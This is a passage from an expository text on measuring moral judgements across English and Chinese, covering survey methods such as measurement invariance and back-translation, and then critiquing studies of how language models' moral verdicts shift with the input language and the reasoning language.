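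The same problem affects experiments that randomly assign bilingual people to a language to see whether a word such as *bu daode* changes their answers. Hong Kong students might judge more leniently in English because it is foreign to them, even if "immoral" and *bu daode* mean the same thing. Adding native English speakers who have learned Chinese would let the researcher separate the effect of using a foreign language from the effect of the word, as with Spanish and English above.

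### The same attitude, a different number

Suppose that everyone reads in their first language. A rating still depends on more than the attitude behind it. Psychologists often write this as:

answer = intercept + loading × attitude + error

The attitude is what the researcher wants to know but can't observe directly. The loading is how far the answer rises when the attitude rises by one point. The intercept is the expected answer when the attitude is zero, so it includes anything that shifts answers regardless of attitude, such as a harsher word in the translation. The error is whatever else affects one person's answer on one occasion, and it averages out in a large group.

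Suppose English and Chinese speakers have the same average attitude towards obeying one's parents, 5, and the loading is 1 in both languages. The intercept is 0 in English and −0.5 in Chinese, because the Chinese wording is slightly stronger and so harder to agree with. The average answer is then 0 + 1 × 5 = 5 in English and −0.5 + 1 × 5 = 4.5 in Chinese. With a large enough sample, this gap will be statistically significant even though the average attitudes are the same.

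Measurement invariance rules this out, and researchers test it at three levels. *Configural* invariance means that answers to the same questions go together in both groups. For example, people in both groups who agree with one statement about obedience also tend to agree with the others. This shows that the questionnaire has the same broad structure in both languages, but it doesn't make the scores comparable.

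*Metric* invariance means that the loadings are equal as well. Researchers can then compare differences within one group to differences within the other. If older people in both groups have an average attitude of 6 and younger people have an average of 5, their average answers in the example are 6 and 5 in English and 5.5 and 4.5 in Chinese. The age gap is 1 in both languages because the intercept cancels out. If the loading in Chinese were 0.8, the gap in Chinese answers would be 0.8, and a researcher might wrongly conclude that age matters less in China.

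*Scalar* invariance means that the intercepts are equal too. Only then does a higher average in one group show a stronger attitude.

To test for these levels, a researcher needs several questions about the same attitude. If Chinese speakers really value obedience less, their answers to all the questions should be lower, in proportion to the loadings. If one answer is much lower than the rest, that question probably works differently in Chinese. But the test can miss a bias that affects every question alike. If the loadings are equal and every Chinese answer is half a point lower, the researcher can't tell from the answers whether Chinese speakers hold a different attitude or just tend to give lower ratings. Comparing averages requires passing the test, but passing doesn't prove that the comparison is fair.

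Most trolley studies ask only one question about each case, so nobody can run the test on them. Comparisons within each group are more trustworthy, because a shift caused by the question affects every case that uses it. In the London researchers' online study, both the English and the Chinese participants were more willing to use the switch than to push the man. Whether the train would kill people or only injure them without lasting effects made no detectable difference in either group. The study also found that the Chinese participants' willingness to act fell further below their estimates of public approval than the English participants' did. This finding is less trustworthy because it depends on comparing two questions, and each may have its own intercept in each language.

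### The Moral Foundations Questionnaire

The best-known questionnaire for comparing moral attitudes across cultures comes from Moral Foundations Theory, which the psychologist Jonathan Haidt and his colleagues developed. According to the theory, people everywhere share a few basic moral concerns, but cultures develop them to different degrees. The original Moral Foundations Questionnaire has 30 items and measures five of these concerns: care for those who suffer, fairness, loyalty to one's group, respect for authority, and purity. One item is "Respect for authority is something all children need to learn." In 2023 Mohammad Atari and colleagues published a revision that divides fairness into equality (equal treatment and outcomes) and proportionality (rewards that match what people contribute).

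The authority item shows how a translation could fail. If the English word made people think of teachers and the Chinese word made them think of officials, a Chinese speaker devoted to her teachers but wary of officials would give a lower rating than an English speaker with the same views. Her rating would also depend less on her attitude to teachers, so the item's loading could differ between the two languages along with its intercept.

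Doğruyol, Alper and Yilmaz tested a short form of the original questionnaire across 30 societies in 2019. The items fell into the same five groups in Western and non-Western samples, but their loadings differed. This supports configural but not metric invariance, so neither average scores nor the sizes of differences within each set of societies can be safely compared between the two sets. Atari and colleagues reported that their revision performed well in 19 populations. They used alignment, which estimates averages while allowing loadings and intercepts to vary somewhat between populations.

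Results across many countries, whether good or poor, can't establish whether two particular translations match. To claim that Chinese speakers value authority more than English speakers do, a researcher would need to show scalar invariance, or a close approximation to it, between the Chinese and English versions in the samples being compared. If only configural invariance holds, the researcher can say that both groups treat authority and care as separate concerns, but not which group values either one more.

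### Habits in using a scale

Some people avoid the ends of a scale, and others tend to agree with whatever they read. If such habits are more common in one group, the groups' ratings can differ without any moral disagreement. The Chinese participants' frequent "neutral" ratings in the orphan experiment may partly reflect such a habit.

Choosing the midpoint pulls a group's averages towards the middle of the scale. Suppose two groups would both rate a kind act 8 and a cruel act 2 on a scale from 1 to 9. If a third of the people in one group choose 5 regardless of the act, that group's averages become 7 and 3. The group now seems less impressed by kindness and more tolerant of cruelty. A midpoint habit should therefore produce gaps in opposite directions on the two sides of the scale.

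The ratings the London researchers collected don't fit that pattern. Across the scenarios and questions, the English averages ran from 25 to 62 out of 100, and the Chinese averages from 20 to 55. A habit of answering near the midpoint could explain why the highest Chinese average was lower than the highest English one, but it should also have made the lowest Chinese average higher. A habit of giving low numbers would fit better, though it would have to affect ratings of willingness to act more than estimates of public approval.

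A midpoint answer can also be sincere. Someone who thinks both choices are equally bad has a moral view, and discarding her answer as a habit would hide it. Researchers can distinguish sincere midpoint answers from habitual ones by adding questions on which nobody should be neutral. Statements worded in opposite directions help identify people who agree with everything, since they will endorse both "Lying is always wrong" and "Lying is sometimes right".

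### What back-translation catches

Back-translation is the usual safeguard against mistranslation. The London researchers had one bilingual person translate the scenarios into Mandarin and another translate them back into English. They then compared the result with the original, made changes and repeated the process until the two English versions were indistinguishable.

Back-translation catches omissions and plain errors. It would have exposed the mismatched questions in Tännsjö and Ahlenius's survey. But it can't show that two words cover the same acts. "Immoral" becomes *bu daode* and then "immoral" again, so it passes even if English and Chinese speakers apply the two words to different acts. A skilled back-translator can also hide a problem by guessing the intended meaning of an awkward Chinese sentence and putting it into good English.

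Researchers can find out more by asking ordinary readers in each language to explain the question in their own words or give examples of acts that the key word describes.

### Who took part

Even a perfect translation can't make up for samples that differ in other ways. The London team recruited all its English participants through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. About half of the original Chinese group also came from Prolific, and the rest were acquaintances of people who had already taken part. Acquaintances often share a background and opinions, so 61 of them provide less evidence about Chinese people in general than 61 strangers would. The Chinese participants were also younger and more educated, with 95% holding a degree, compared with 83% of the English participants.

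Differences in age and education between the samples could affect how willing people are to intervene, or how they use a percentage scale, though the researchers write that it is unclear how such differences could account for their results. Adjusting for age statistically helps only if the samples overlap enough in age, and if being 27 means roughly the same thing in both places. A Chinese 27-year-old and an English one grew up with different schools, family sizes and job markets, and some of these may be part of the cultural difference the researchers want to measure.

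Comparing students with students removes some of these problems but introduces others. A country's students may differ from its other citizens, and may differ more in one country than in the other. Chinese students abroad may also answer differently from people who never left China, and even Gold and colleagues' comparison group of other foreign students can't show how those people would have answered.

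### Checking a reported difference

A reader who comes across a claim that English and Chinese speakers differ morally can ask:

- Did both groups answer the same question, such as whether the act is wrong or whether they would do it?
- Did everyone read it in their first language? If not, would the foreign-language effect widen the gap or narrow it?
- If the claim compares average scores on a questionnaire, did the researchers establish scalar invariance for these two language versions?
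- Could a habit such as choosing the midpoint produce the same pattern?
- Did the researchers check how ordinary readers understand the key moral words, as well as translating them back?
- Are the groups similar in age, education, country of residence and method of recruitment?
- How large is the gap compared with the spread within each group, and has it appeared in other samples with different wording?

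## How models' verdicts differ between English and Chinese

A language model may condemn an act in Chinese but allow it in English because the translation used a stronger word, which can also explain differences between people's answers. Readers may also confuse the claim that a model answers differently in Chinese with the similar-sounding claim that it answers as Chinese people do.

Suppose 80% of English speakers and 50% of Chinese speakers approve of flipping the switch. Researchers give three models many versions of the case in both languages and count how often each model approves.

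| | In English | In Chinese |
|---|---|---|
| People | 80% | 50% |
| Model A | 65% | 65% |
| Model B | 100% | 70% |
| Model C | 60% | 70% |

The verdicts of Models B and C *differ* between the languages. Only Model B's verdicts *track* the human difference, meaning that they shift in the same direction as people's. A model *matches* people better the closer its verdicts are to those of each group. Model A is 15 points away from both groups and the other two models are 20 points away, so Model A matches people best even though its verdicts don't depend on the language. A model that matched both groups exactly would also track the difference between them, but a model can match both approximately without tracking it.

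Researchers have shown that models' verdicts differ between English and Chinese, and have measured roughly how well some models match people in each language. If a model took on some of Chinese speakers' morals when it answered in Chinese, we would expect its verdicts to differ between the two languages in the same way that people's do. None of the results below establishes that they do.

Some of the first comparisons used the Defining Issues Test, in which people read a dilemma, choose an action and then rank the considerations that mattered to them. In 2024 Khandelwal, Agarwal and colleagues gave a multilingual version to GPT-4, ChatGPT and Llama2Chat-70B, all now long out of date. The models' verdicts varied considerably with the language. Their reasoning scored lower in Hindi and Swahili than in English, Chinese, Spanish and Russian, with no clear ranking among those four.

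### Thirteen models in six languages

Farid, Lin and colleagues (2025) made a much larger comparison in *One Model, Many Morals*. They tested 13 open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Four are versions of Qwen3.5 and four of Gemma 4, both released in 2026 and added when the paper was revised. The others are Llama 3.1 8B, Llama 3.2 3B, Llama 3.3 70B, Mistral 7B and OLMo 2 32B. The number before the B is how many billions of parameters the model has, parameters being the internal numbers that training adjusts. None of the 13 has more than 70 billion, so the results may not hold for larger commercial models.

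The cases came from four collections:

- **MoralExceptQA** has 148 English cases in which somebody breaks a rule, perhaps for a good reason.
- **ETHICS** is a large English collection in five parts, on commonsense morality, duties, justice, utilitarianism and virtue.
- **CMoralEval** is a Chinese collection, from which the researchers made 6,072 yes-or-no questions.
- **UniMoral** has separate human answers for each of the six languages in the study (English, Chinese, Arabic, Hindi, Russian and Spanish). The researchers used 194 of its cases.

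The first three collections were translated by machine. Each model received the instructions and the case in one language and had to reason in that language too. A verdict flip (a change of verdict when only the language changes) could therefore come from reading the case in another language or from reasoning in it. A different experiment separates these two possible causes.

The models' English and Chinese verdicts differed 21% of the time on the cases from English sources. On the Chinese cases they differed 18% of the time, less than for any other pair of languages.

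A model may change its verdict even when the language stays the same, so language may not account for all of the one in five verdicts that differ between English and Chinese. Jin, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2024), in *Language Model Alignment in Multilingual Trolley Problems*, tested the effect of rewording on two older models, Llama 3 8B and 70B. They reworded the opening sentence of their cases in five ways, in each of 14 languages. Two wordings in the same language led to different choices about 19% of the time. Farid and colleagues used different models and cases, so this isn't an exact baseline. But it suggests that many of the flips between English and Chinese could come from small changes in wording, which every translation makes.

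Translation errors could add to the differences between languages. Farid and colleagues checked for them with a program that represents each text as a point, placing texts with similar meanings close together. The six versions of a scenario were close together. This check would catch a translation about the wrong subject, but it would miss one that replaced "wrong" with a slightly stronger word, because the two versions would still be close.

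### Why English scores highest

The researchers used weighted F1, a score from 0 to 1, to measure how well the models' verdicts matched people's. For each possible verdict, such as "permissible", F1 combines two proportions. Precision, *P*, is the share of the model's verdicts of that kind that people also gave. Recall, *R*, is the share of people's verdicts of that kind that the model also gave. F1 is 2*PR*/(*P* + *R*), and the weighted score is the average F1 across verdicts, weighted by how common each verdict is. If the two possible verdicts are equally common, random guessing scores about 0.5.

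Averaging the published scores of the 13 models gives these results:

| Cases | Whose judgements | Score in Chinese | Score in English |
|---|---|---|---|
| MoralExceptQA | English source | 0.56 | 0.72 |
| ETHICS, commonsense | English source | 0.82 | 0.93 |
| ETHICS, duties | English source | 0.59 | 0.77 |
| ETHICS, justice | English source | 0.75 | 0.77 |
| ETHICS, virtue | English source | 0.86 | 0.92 |
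| CMoralEval | Chinese source | 0.46 | 0.52 |
| UniMoral | Each language's own speakers | 0.62 | 0.75 |

English also leads in the remaining part of ETHICS, on utilitarianism. A lead on the English collections isn't surprising, since the translations may have lost something and some models' training data may have included the original cases and answers. Farid and colleagues find it striking that English leads on the other two collections too. They conclude that neither translation nor the source of the human judgements can explain it.

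The evidence from CMoralEval is weak. The researchers write in one place that models score highest in English on these cases, and in another that they score highest in Russian. The published scores average 0.52 in English, 0.51 in Russian and 0.46 in Chinese, so models do about as well as a coin toss in all three. Seven of the 13 models, including all four versions of Qwen3.5, score higher in Chinese than in English. The English lead comes entirely from three Gemma models, and without them the average is 0.49 in Chinese and 0.45 in English. One of the three, Gemma 4 12B, scores 0.71 in English and 0.10 in Chinese. A score so far below chance probably means many replies were unreadable or swapped the answer codes.

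The CMoralEval results also show that a model can give the same verdict in both languages without matching people in either. If a model agrees with the Chinese annotators half the time in each language, and its two verdicts differ 18% of the time, then both its verdicts contradict the annotators' in about 41% of cases. Some of this disagreement may be due to the format. The researchers turned the correct and incorrect options from multiple-choice questions into separate yes-or-no questions, but an option that is worse than another may still be permissible.

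### Whether UniMoral removes the effect of translation

UniMoral seems to offer better evidence, because it compares models' answers in each language with the choices of that language's speakers. Farid and colleagues describe the cases and the human judgements as native to each language, which would rule out translation as an explanation.

Only the judgements in the dataset were originally made in both languages, since the cases all began in English. Kumar and Jurgens (2025), who built the dataset, report in *Are Rules Meant to be Broken?* that a language model wrote some of the cases by imitating dilemmas from psychological tests, and that a model rewrote the others from posts on Reddit, an English-language discussion site. They then translated everything by machine and had people check the results. The Chinese versions may still be less clear than the English ones, and the situations may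 be less familiar to Chinese readers.

The human answers are also an unreliable standard. Three people judged each case in each language, and the majority's choice was counted as correct. Suppose 80% of English speakers would choose the same action in every case. The majority of three randomly chosen people will choose that action about 90% of the time, so a model that always gives the more popular answer will match the recorded answer in only about 90% of cases. If Chinese speakers are more divided, with 70% choosing the more popular action, the figure falls to about 78%. That difference is nearly as large as the gap in the scores, even though the model would be equally good at predicting both groups. Kumar and Jurgens' data could show whether the Chinese annotators were more divided.

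The annotators also answered the question "Which action would you choose?" Like the Leicester students, they may not choose the action they think is right.

The four Gemma models again account for much of English's lead. They average 0.42 in Chinese and 0.73 in English, while the other nine models average 0.71 and 0.76. With 194 cases, chance could produce a five-point gap. But 12 of the 13 models score higher in English, so the lead may be real, though it's probably small for most of them.

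The simplest explanation for the closer match in English is that models understand cases better in English, the language most of them were trained on most. A model that misreads more cases in Chinese will agree less with everyone when asked in Chinese, including Chinese people. The closer match in English therefore doesn't show that the models hold English speakers' values, or that Chinese users should ask in English if they want answers close to Chinese opinion.

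### Similar reasons in both languages

Farid and colleagues also compared the models' explanations. They focused on Qwen3.5-27B, which had the highest average score, and used Llama 3.3 70B to rate how far each explanation drew on ten ethical theories. Utilitarianism received the most weight in five of the six languages, including English and Chinese, with 38% to 56% of the total. In Hindi, deontology came first. The Chinese explanations drew on several other theories, but didn't especially emphasize harmony or the group. The steps in the explanations were also broadly similar across languages. In every language, most explanations stated the problem and applied an ethical theory, and few suggested consulting anyone.

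The researchers conclude that models' reasons are more alike across languages than their verdicts are. This is possible because people can draw opposite conclusions from the same fact. In one example, somebody stops exercising with a trainer because the trainer is taking a break after overworking. The English and Chinese explanations treat the trainer's exhaustion as a fair reason to stop. The Arabic explanation also mentions that she can't train clients effectively, but rejects the excuse.

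But the study's design makes the reasons in the two languages look more alike than they otherwise might. Many of the prompts name a theory and tell the model to apply it. The prompt for the utilitarian cases, for example, tells the model to act as an expert in utilitarian ethics. A model that follows this instruction in both languages will give utilitarian reasons in both.

The list of theories also omits Confucian ethics. If a Chinese explanation appeals to what a son owes his father, the rating model has to classify it under another theory, such as care ethics, virtue ethics or deontology. A human expert checked 40 of the ratings and mostly agreed with them, but 20 were of English explanations and 20 of Hindi ones, so none of the Chinese ratings were checked. The results are better evidence that Qwen3.5-27B can apply the same theory in both languages than that it would choose the same theory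 on its own.

To find where the explanations came from, the researchers also searched the training data of OLMo 2 32B, chosen because its data are public, for phrases in the model's answers. Only about 3% of the words in its answers, in both English and Chinese, were in passages that exactly matched the training data. Among the identifiable web pages that the matching text came from, 97% of those for English answers were in English and 89% of those for Chinese answers were in Chinese. So the model can produce similar arguments in the two languages without drawing its phrases from the same pages.

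Matching phrases in OLMo 2's answers to pages in its training data doesn't reveal where its moral verdicts come from. The most frequent matches for Chinese answers include essay-writing services, articles about the video-game industry and a page about a restaurant's design. Farid and colleagues caution that a matching phrase doesn't show that a page influenced the verdict. OLMo 2 was also trained mainly on English, so it may be a poor guide to models trained on more Chinese.

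### Comparing models with Moral Machine visitors

UniMoral keeps only the majority choice of the people who answer each case. Jin and colleagues instead compared models' choices with the proportions of people who made each choice on the Moral Machine website. Their dataset, MultiTP, has 460 written cases based on the website's self-driving car scenarios. They translated the cases into 107 languages with Google Translate and presented the two groups of possible victims in both orders. To prevent evasive replies, they wrote the start of the model's answer, up to "it should save...".

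They describe each set of answers by six numbers, each between 0 and 1. These are the proportions of relevant cases in which the answer spares humans over pets, more lives over fewer, women over men, the young over the old, the fit over the less fit, and people of higher social status over those of lower status. If *h*₁ to *h*₆ are the people's six numbers and *m*₁ to *m*₆ are the model's, the misalignment score is

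√[(*h*₁ − *m*₁)² + (*h*₂ − *m*₂)² + … + (*h*₆ − *m*₆)²].

A score of 0 is a perfect match. The worst possible score is √6, or about 2.45.

Of the 19 models, all from 2024 or earlier, Llama 3.1 70B came closest to people overall. It scored 0.38 in Chinese and 0.58 in English, the scores it would get if every preference differed from people's by about 16 percentage points in Chinese and 24 in English. So it matched people better in Chinese on these cases, whereas *One Model, Many Morals* usually found the reverse. Across the 107 languages, most models' scores did not correlate significantly with each language's number of speakers.

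The model could have scored better in Chinese without changing its answers to suit Chinese speakers. Suppose people favour the young over the old 75% of the time in English-speaking countries and 60% of the time in China, while the model does so 55% of the time in both languages. If it matches people exactly on the other five preferences, its score is 0.20 in English and 0.05 in Chinese. It seems better aligned in Chinese only because people in China happen to be closer to the answer it gives in both languages.

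Something like this may have happened with Llama 3.1 70B. Jin and colleagues sorted the languages into four clusters by the model's preferences, and English and Chinese fell into the same cluster. The model's preferences in the two languages can still differ, but they were similar enough that much of the gap in the scores could come from differences between the people.

The score also penalises consistency. If 75% of people would spare the young in each case, a model that always spares the young agrees with the majority every time but misses the human proportion by 25 percentage points. GPT-4o mini, which had the worst score, tended to give all-or-nothing answers like this, such as always sparing humans over pets. The same behaviour would score well on weighted F1, so a model can do well on one measure and badly on the other without either result being a mistake.

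The comparison is also imprecise because the website recorded its visitors' locations, while the models' answers vary by language. A single score for Chinese can't show whether the model is closer to people in Taiwan or in mainland China.

### Testing whether models follow the case

Some of the difference between models' verdicts in English and Chinese may have nothing to do with values. The MCLASH dataset, introduced in *MET* (Lee, Kwon and colleagues, July 2026), helps to show this because its correct answers don't depend on public opinion. Each case describes a situation and a character with particular values, and the model has to judge an act from that character's point of view.

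In one English case, a fire chief let off-duty firefighters take wood for their own use. The model is asked whether a particular character would find it acceptable to punish the chief. This character cares about ethical conduct in public service but also thinks people should forgive honest mistakes, so the model should answer "ambiguous". Qwen3-4B answered yes, which took into account the character's concern for ethical standards but not for forgiveness.

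Lee and colleagues translated the situations into Chinese and adapted them for China. A larger model replaced American names, companies and customs with ones that would make sense there, and native speakers corrected the results. The researchers dropped situations that didn't fit, leaving 264 of the original 345.

MET prompts a model to choose relevant ideas from a list of 37, such as care ethics or step-by-step reasoning, and then use them to judge the case. With this method, Qwen3-4B scored 71.0 out of 100 in English and 59.2 in Chinese, on a version of F1 that gives "yes", "no" and "ambiguous" equal weight. After extra training in how to use the ideas, it scored 73.8 and 62.3, so the gap barely changed.

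Because the case states the character's values, a wrong answer is a failure to work out what follows from them, not a moral disagreement. If a model makes more of these errors in Chinese, it will also misjudge ordinary moral cases more often in Chinese, which will flip some verdicts. This supports the explanation that models score higher in English because they follow the cases better. The support is modest because Qwen3-4B is a small model from 2025, and the adapted Chinese situations may be harder than the English ones. Testing the model on the English versions of the same 264 situations would give a fairer comparison.

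Lee and colleagues also claim that the ideas that most improve the model's score in each language reflect that language's culture. In Chinese, the score improved substantially when the prompt included contractarianism, the theory that moral obligations come from agreements between people. Lee and colleagues link this to Confucian ideas of mutual obligation. The comparison is strained because a Confucian son owes his parents respect whether or not he ever agreed to it. Because the correct answers follow from the characters' stated values, an idea may also improve the score just by helping the model reason, even if Chinese speakers don't hold it.

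### Looking for signs of tracking

UniMoral's annotators filled in the revised Moral Foundations Questionnaire, and Farid and colleagues tested whether the annotators' scores for each moral concern predicted which action the models chose. Only the fairness scores did in English, and none did in Chinese. The researchers interpret this as evidence that models don't adapt to the values of each community.

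But the test could easily have given this result even if the models did adapt. The scores for a case describe whichever three people happened to answer it, and the models did not have those scores. There is also no reason to expect the first of the two actions to be consistently more caring or more loyal. A model's choices could therefore follow Chinese opinion perfectly and still be unrelated to those three people's scores.

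Another result looks more like tracking. When the models answered the original Moral Foundations Questionnaire in English, they rated loyalty and authority below care, but in Chinese they rated all five concerns fairly evenly. This fits the common belief that Chinese speakers value loyalty and authority more. Farid and colleagues give the result little weight because a model's answers to a questionnaire can depend on how the prompt is worded. It's also unclear what the models would be tracking, since people's average scores on this questionnaire aren't safely comparable between Western and non-Western samples.

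UniMoral could support a more direct test, because speakers of both languages answered the same cases. Researchers could select the cases where most English speakers chose one action and most Chinese speakers chose the other. If a model's verdicts differ between languages in the same way as people's, they should change with the language more often in these cases than in the rest, and when they change, they should match the majority choice in each language.

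Three annotators per case in each language are too few to show which human differences a model ought to track. Even if 70% of English speakers and 70% of Chinese speakers favoured the same action in every case, the majority of three English speakers would differ from the majority of three Chinese speakers about a third of the time by chance. Researchers would need many more answers to each case. The 16 cases that Kumar and Jurgens built around politeness would be a good place to start, because their Chinese-speaking annotators gave politeness particular weight when explaining their choices.

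## Why a model's verdict changes with the language

A model given a case in Chinese instead of English usually reasons in Chinese too, so a different verdict could come from the input language or the reasoning language.

Li, Kang and De Bie (2026), in *Untangling Input Language from Reasoning Language*, varied the language of the case and the language of the model's reasoning separately. In one case, a young man's girlfriend of six months, a recovering addict, is pregnant, and his wealthy parents refuse to support her financially unless she takes a paternity test. A model condemned the parents when it reasoned in English and sided with them when it reasoned in Chinese, regardless of which language the case was written in.

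### Four versions of every case

Li and colleagues used two sets of cases. One has 847 posts from "Am I the Asshole?", a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they acted wrongly. The other has 1,048 cases adapted from CMoralEval, a Chinese collection of 14,964 explicit moral scenarios and 15,424 dilemmas. According to *CMoralEval* (2024), the collection draws on a Chinese television programme that discusses moral norms through stories from society, and on newspapers and academic papers that report misconduct. Li and colleagues kept only the Chinese cases with a clear conflict and rewrote them as first-person posts to match the Reddit ones. The sets still differ in subject. The Reddit posts are mostly about families and households, while the Chinese cases are mostly about workplaces, professional duties and public rules.

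Language models translated each case into the other language. The model being tested then read the case in English or Chinese and was instructed to reason in English or Chinese, which gives four combinations. In all four, it had to say whether the poster was "the asshole", explained in the prompt as having acted wrongly. The blame rate is the percentage of posters for whom it said yes.

Of the 13 models, all from 2025, nine could be compared in all four combinations. Gemini 2.5 Flash and o4-mini did not reason in Chinese when told to, and Kimi K2 and Llama 4 Maverick don't write out their reasoning.

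Suppose one model has these blame rates:

| | Reasoning in English | Reasoning in Chinese |
|---|---|---|
| Case in English | 40% | 32% |
| Case in Chinese | 38% | 31% |

The *input effect* is how much the blame rate changes when only the language of the case changes, averaged over the two reasoning languages. Here it is (|38 − 40| + |31 − 32|) / 2 = 1.5 points. The *reasoning effect* is how much the blame rate changes when only the reasoning language changes, averaged over the two versions of the case. Here it is (|32 − 40| + |31 − 38|) / 2 = 7.5 points.

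Both formulas ignore the direction of the change, so a rise and a fall can't cancel out. But chance alone can then produce an effect above zero. If 18% of the verdicts on 847 cases flipped at random, the blame rate would move up or down by more than a percentage point on average.

### Blame rates and flipped verdicts

Li and colleagues report an average reasoning effect of 7.2 points on the Reddit cases and 6.9 on the Chinese ones. The input effects are about half as large, at 3.5 and 3.3. Effect sizes vary widely between models. Changing the reasoning language moved the blame rate of Baidu's Ernie 4.5 by more than 20 points on the Reddit cases, but changing either the reasoning language or the input language moved Claude Sonnet 4's by less than three.

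These averages don't match the blame rates published in the same paper. Putting those rates into the formulas gives a reasoning effect of 11.3 points and an input effect of 7.2 on the Reddit cases, and 6.2 and 2.0 on the Chinese ones. Reasoning language still has the larger effect on average, and in every model on the Chinese cases. On the Reddit cases, its effect is clearly larger in only four of the nine models (Ernie, Qwen, Magistral and DeepSeek). Some of the Reddit figures must also be wrong. Grok 4's blame rates differ by 19 points when only the reasoning language changes, yet Li and colleagues report that this change flipped only 12% of its verdicts. They discarded too few replies to explain the discrepancy.

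The blame rate is also a poor guide to how often users would get a different answer. If ten posters go from blamed to cleared and ten others go the other way, 20 verdicts have flipped but the blame rate is the same. The language of the case and the reasoning language flip verdicts about equally often. On the Reddit cases, changing either one flipped 18% of verdicts on average. On the Chinese cases, the averages were 16% for the language of the case and 13% for the reasoning language.

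When the reasoning on the Reddit cases changed from English to Chinese, 68% of the verdicts that flipped went from blame to no blame. Changing the language of the case flipped verdicts in both directions, in roughly equal numbers. Small differences in wording would produce roughly the same pattern, and Jin and her co-authors found that rewording a case within one language changed about as many choices in older models. Li and colleagues did not reword their English cases for comparison, so wording could explain most of the flips that came from changing the language of the case. It is less likely to explain why reasoning in Chinese led to more lenient verdicts.

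Changing both languages together shows how much difference an ordinary user might notice. Across all 13 models, the blame rate on the Reddit cases was 5.9 points lower (confidence interval 1.1 to 10.6) when everything was in Chinese than when everything was in English. On the Chinese cases, it was 3.7 points lower. But some models were stricter in Chinese. Gemini blamed 61% of the Reddit posters in Chinese and 52% in English, and Nvidia's Nemotron had a blame rate 14 points higher in Chinese on the Chinese cases.

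Li and colleagues also estimate that about half of the Reddit verdicts that flip when both languages change would flip if either one changed alone. To calculate this, they treat the share of verdicts that differ when both languages change as the share that flip under at least one of the two changes. The two shares can be very different, because a verdict may flip when the case is translated and flip back when the reasoning is in Chinese too. They call the figure an approximation and note that they did not count the cases directly.

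### Stricter standards or different values

A model that clears more people in Chinese than in English may have the same moral priorities in both languages but a higher threshold for blame in Chinese, which is how Li and colleagues interpret their results. The distinction matters because a developer could correct a general change in strictness more easily than a change in priorities.

To test the idea, they had five models rate how far each poster was guided by the six concerns in the revised Moral Foundations Questionnaire, on a scale from −2 to +2. The researchers divided authority into family authority and institutional authority, because Confucian ethics treats filial piety and loyalty to institutions as separate virtues. That made seven ratings. For each model in each combination of languages, they then fitted the equation

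log(*p* / (1 − *p*)) = intercept + weight₁ × rating₁ + … + weight₇ × rating₇

where *p* is the probability that the model blames the poster. The intercept describes how strict the model is when every rating is zero. For Ernie on the Reddit cases, it was 0.22 when everything was in English and −0.94 when everything was in Chinese. These values correspond to blaming 55% and 28% of such posters.

The weights show how each concern changes the verdict. For example, the weight for care was negative, so models blamed people less if care for others had guided them. The order of the weights hardly depended on the language, with an average correlation of 0.88 between the orders. Farid and colleagues found a similar resemblance with a different method. In both English and Chinese, words about care and fairness in a case made their models more likely to permit the act, while words about loyalty, authority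 and purity made them less likely to.

These results are evidence against a wholesale change of values, but they don't rule out smaller changes, because two sets of weights can have the same order and very different sizes. In all nine models, the weight for purity on the Reddit cases was more negative when everything was in Chinese. Grok's went from −0.07 to −0.32 and Claude's from −0.10 to −0.24, so both became more forgiving of people guided by purity. The size of this change is uncertain, because the five rating models agreed less about purity than about any other concern.

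A change in values can also show up as a change in the intercept. None of the seven ratings covers whether the poster invaded somebody's privacy. If a model gives privacy less weight when it reasons in Chinese, it will clear more of the people who told other people's secrets. This may appear in the equation as a lower intercept, as if the model had become more lenient about everything. The ratings leave a lot out. Given one poster the model blamed and one it cleared, the equation identifies which is which about 77% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

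A stricter standard for blame can't fully explain the flips. If reasoning in Chinese only raised the threshold for blame, every flip would be from blame to no blame, but about a third went the other way. Some of these may be noise, though others could come from giving a consideration more weight in Chinese.

Li and colleagues' examples don't fit well with their interpretation that the reasoning language "activates different moral frameworks on identical facts". In one case, a woman's husband discovers that her brother has a daughter outside his marriage, and she tells her parents. When everything was in English, the model blamed her for violating her brother's privacy. When everything was in Chinese, it cleared her because she had acted out of concern for truth and responsibility within the family. In another case, the administrator of a discussion site deletes every controversial thread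 about a public figure. The model called this censorship in English but defended it as keeping order in Chinese.

In both cases the model seems to have judged by a different consideration, not just more gently. But the researchers chose these examples because the verdict had flipped and the moral ratings had changed a lot, so they don't show how often this happens. The examples also compare the all-English version with the all-Chinese one, so they can't show that the reasoning language was responsible, which is the problem the experiment was designed to solve.

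A better test would have the models rate how wrong each act was, from 0 to 100. If only strictness changes, the acts should stay in nearly the same order from worst to best in both languages, even though the Chinese ratings are lower. If values change, cases about privacy or family duty should move up or down the list together.

### Other explanations for the leniency

To get reasoning in Chinese, the researchers told each model, "You are a native Chinese speaker who thinks exclusively in Chinese." This instruction assigns a character as well as a language, and some models seem to have answered as that character. In one Reddit post, a woman who had taken in her sister's family asked her sister and brother-in-law to stop showering together. In its Chinese answer, a model found her not at fault, partly because shared bathing "can cause awkwardness in Chinese family culture", though the original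 post never describes the family as Chinese.

Ernie's results suggest that the instruction matters a lot. Li and colleagues report that when Ernie read the Chinese cases in Chinese, it always reasoned in Chinese, even when told to reason in English. Yet it blamed 44% of posters when told to be a native English speaker and 32% when told to be a native Chinese speaker. If that is right, the reasoning language can't have caused the 12-point gap. The assigned character might have caused it, or the language of the short explanation that accompanies the verdict. Without the three models that often didn't follow the instruction, the average reasoning effect falls to 5.2 points, compared with an input effect of 3.5.

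The researchers tried to measure the influence of the assigned character by giving three models 30 cases with a different instruction, which was to answer in Chinese but apply the same moral standards as in English. The share of verdicts that differed from the model's English ones fell from 50% to 37% for Ernie, from 29% to 25% for Qwen and from 12% to 8% for Claude. These drops amount to four verdicts for Ernie and one each for Qwen and Claude, so they are very weak evidence. A more useful comparison would be an instruction to reason in Chinese, with no character and no mention of standards.

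The word "asshole" could also change the verdict, because a model that reasons in Chinese has to find its own equivalent. If it chooses a harsher insult, it will judge that fewer people deserve it, much as many Beijing students condemned killing but did not call it *bu daode*. The prompt reduces this risk by explaining that the word means "acted wrongly". Asking only whether the poster acted wrongly would remove the risk.

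Li and colleagues worry more about the length of the reasoning, which had about a quarter as many characters in Chinese as in English. A model that deliberates less may be less likely to find fault. But counting characters exaggerates the difference, because each Chinese character carries more meaning. "Filial piety" takes 12 characters in English, counting the space, and one in Chinese (孝). A Chinese translation often has only about a third as many characters as the English original, so the models may have deliberated nearly as much in both languages. Counting the considerations each answer mentions would be a fairer measure.

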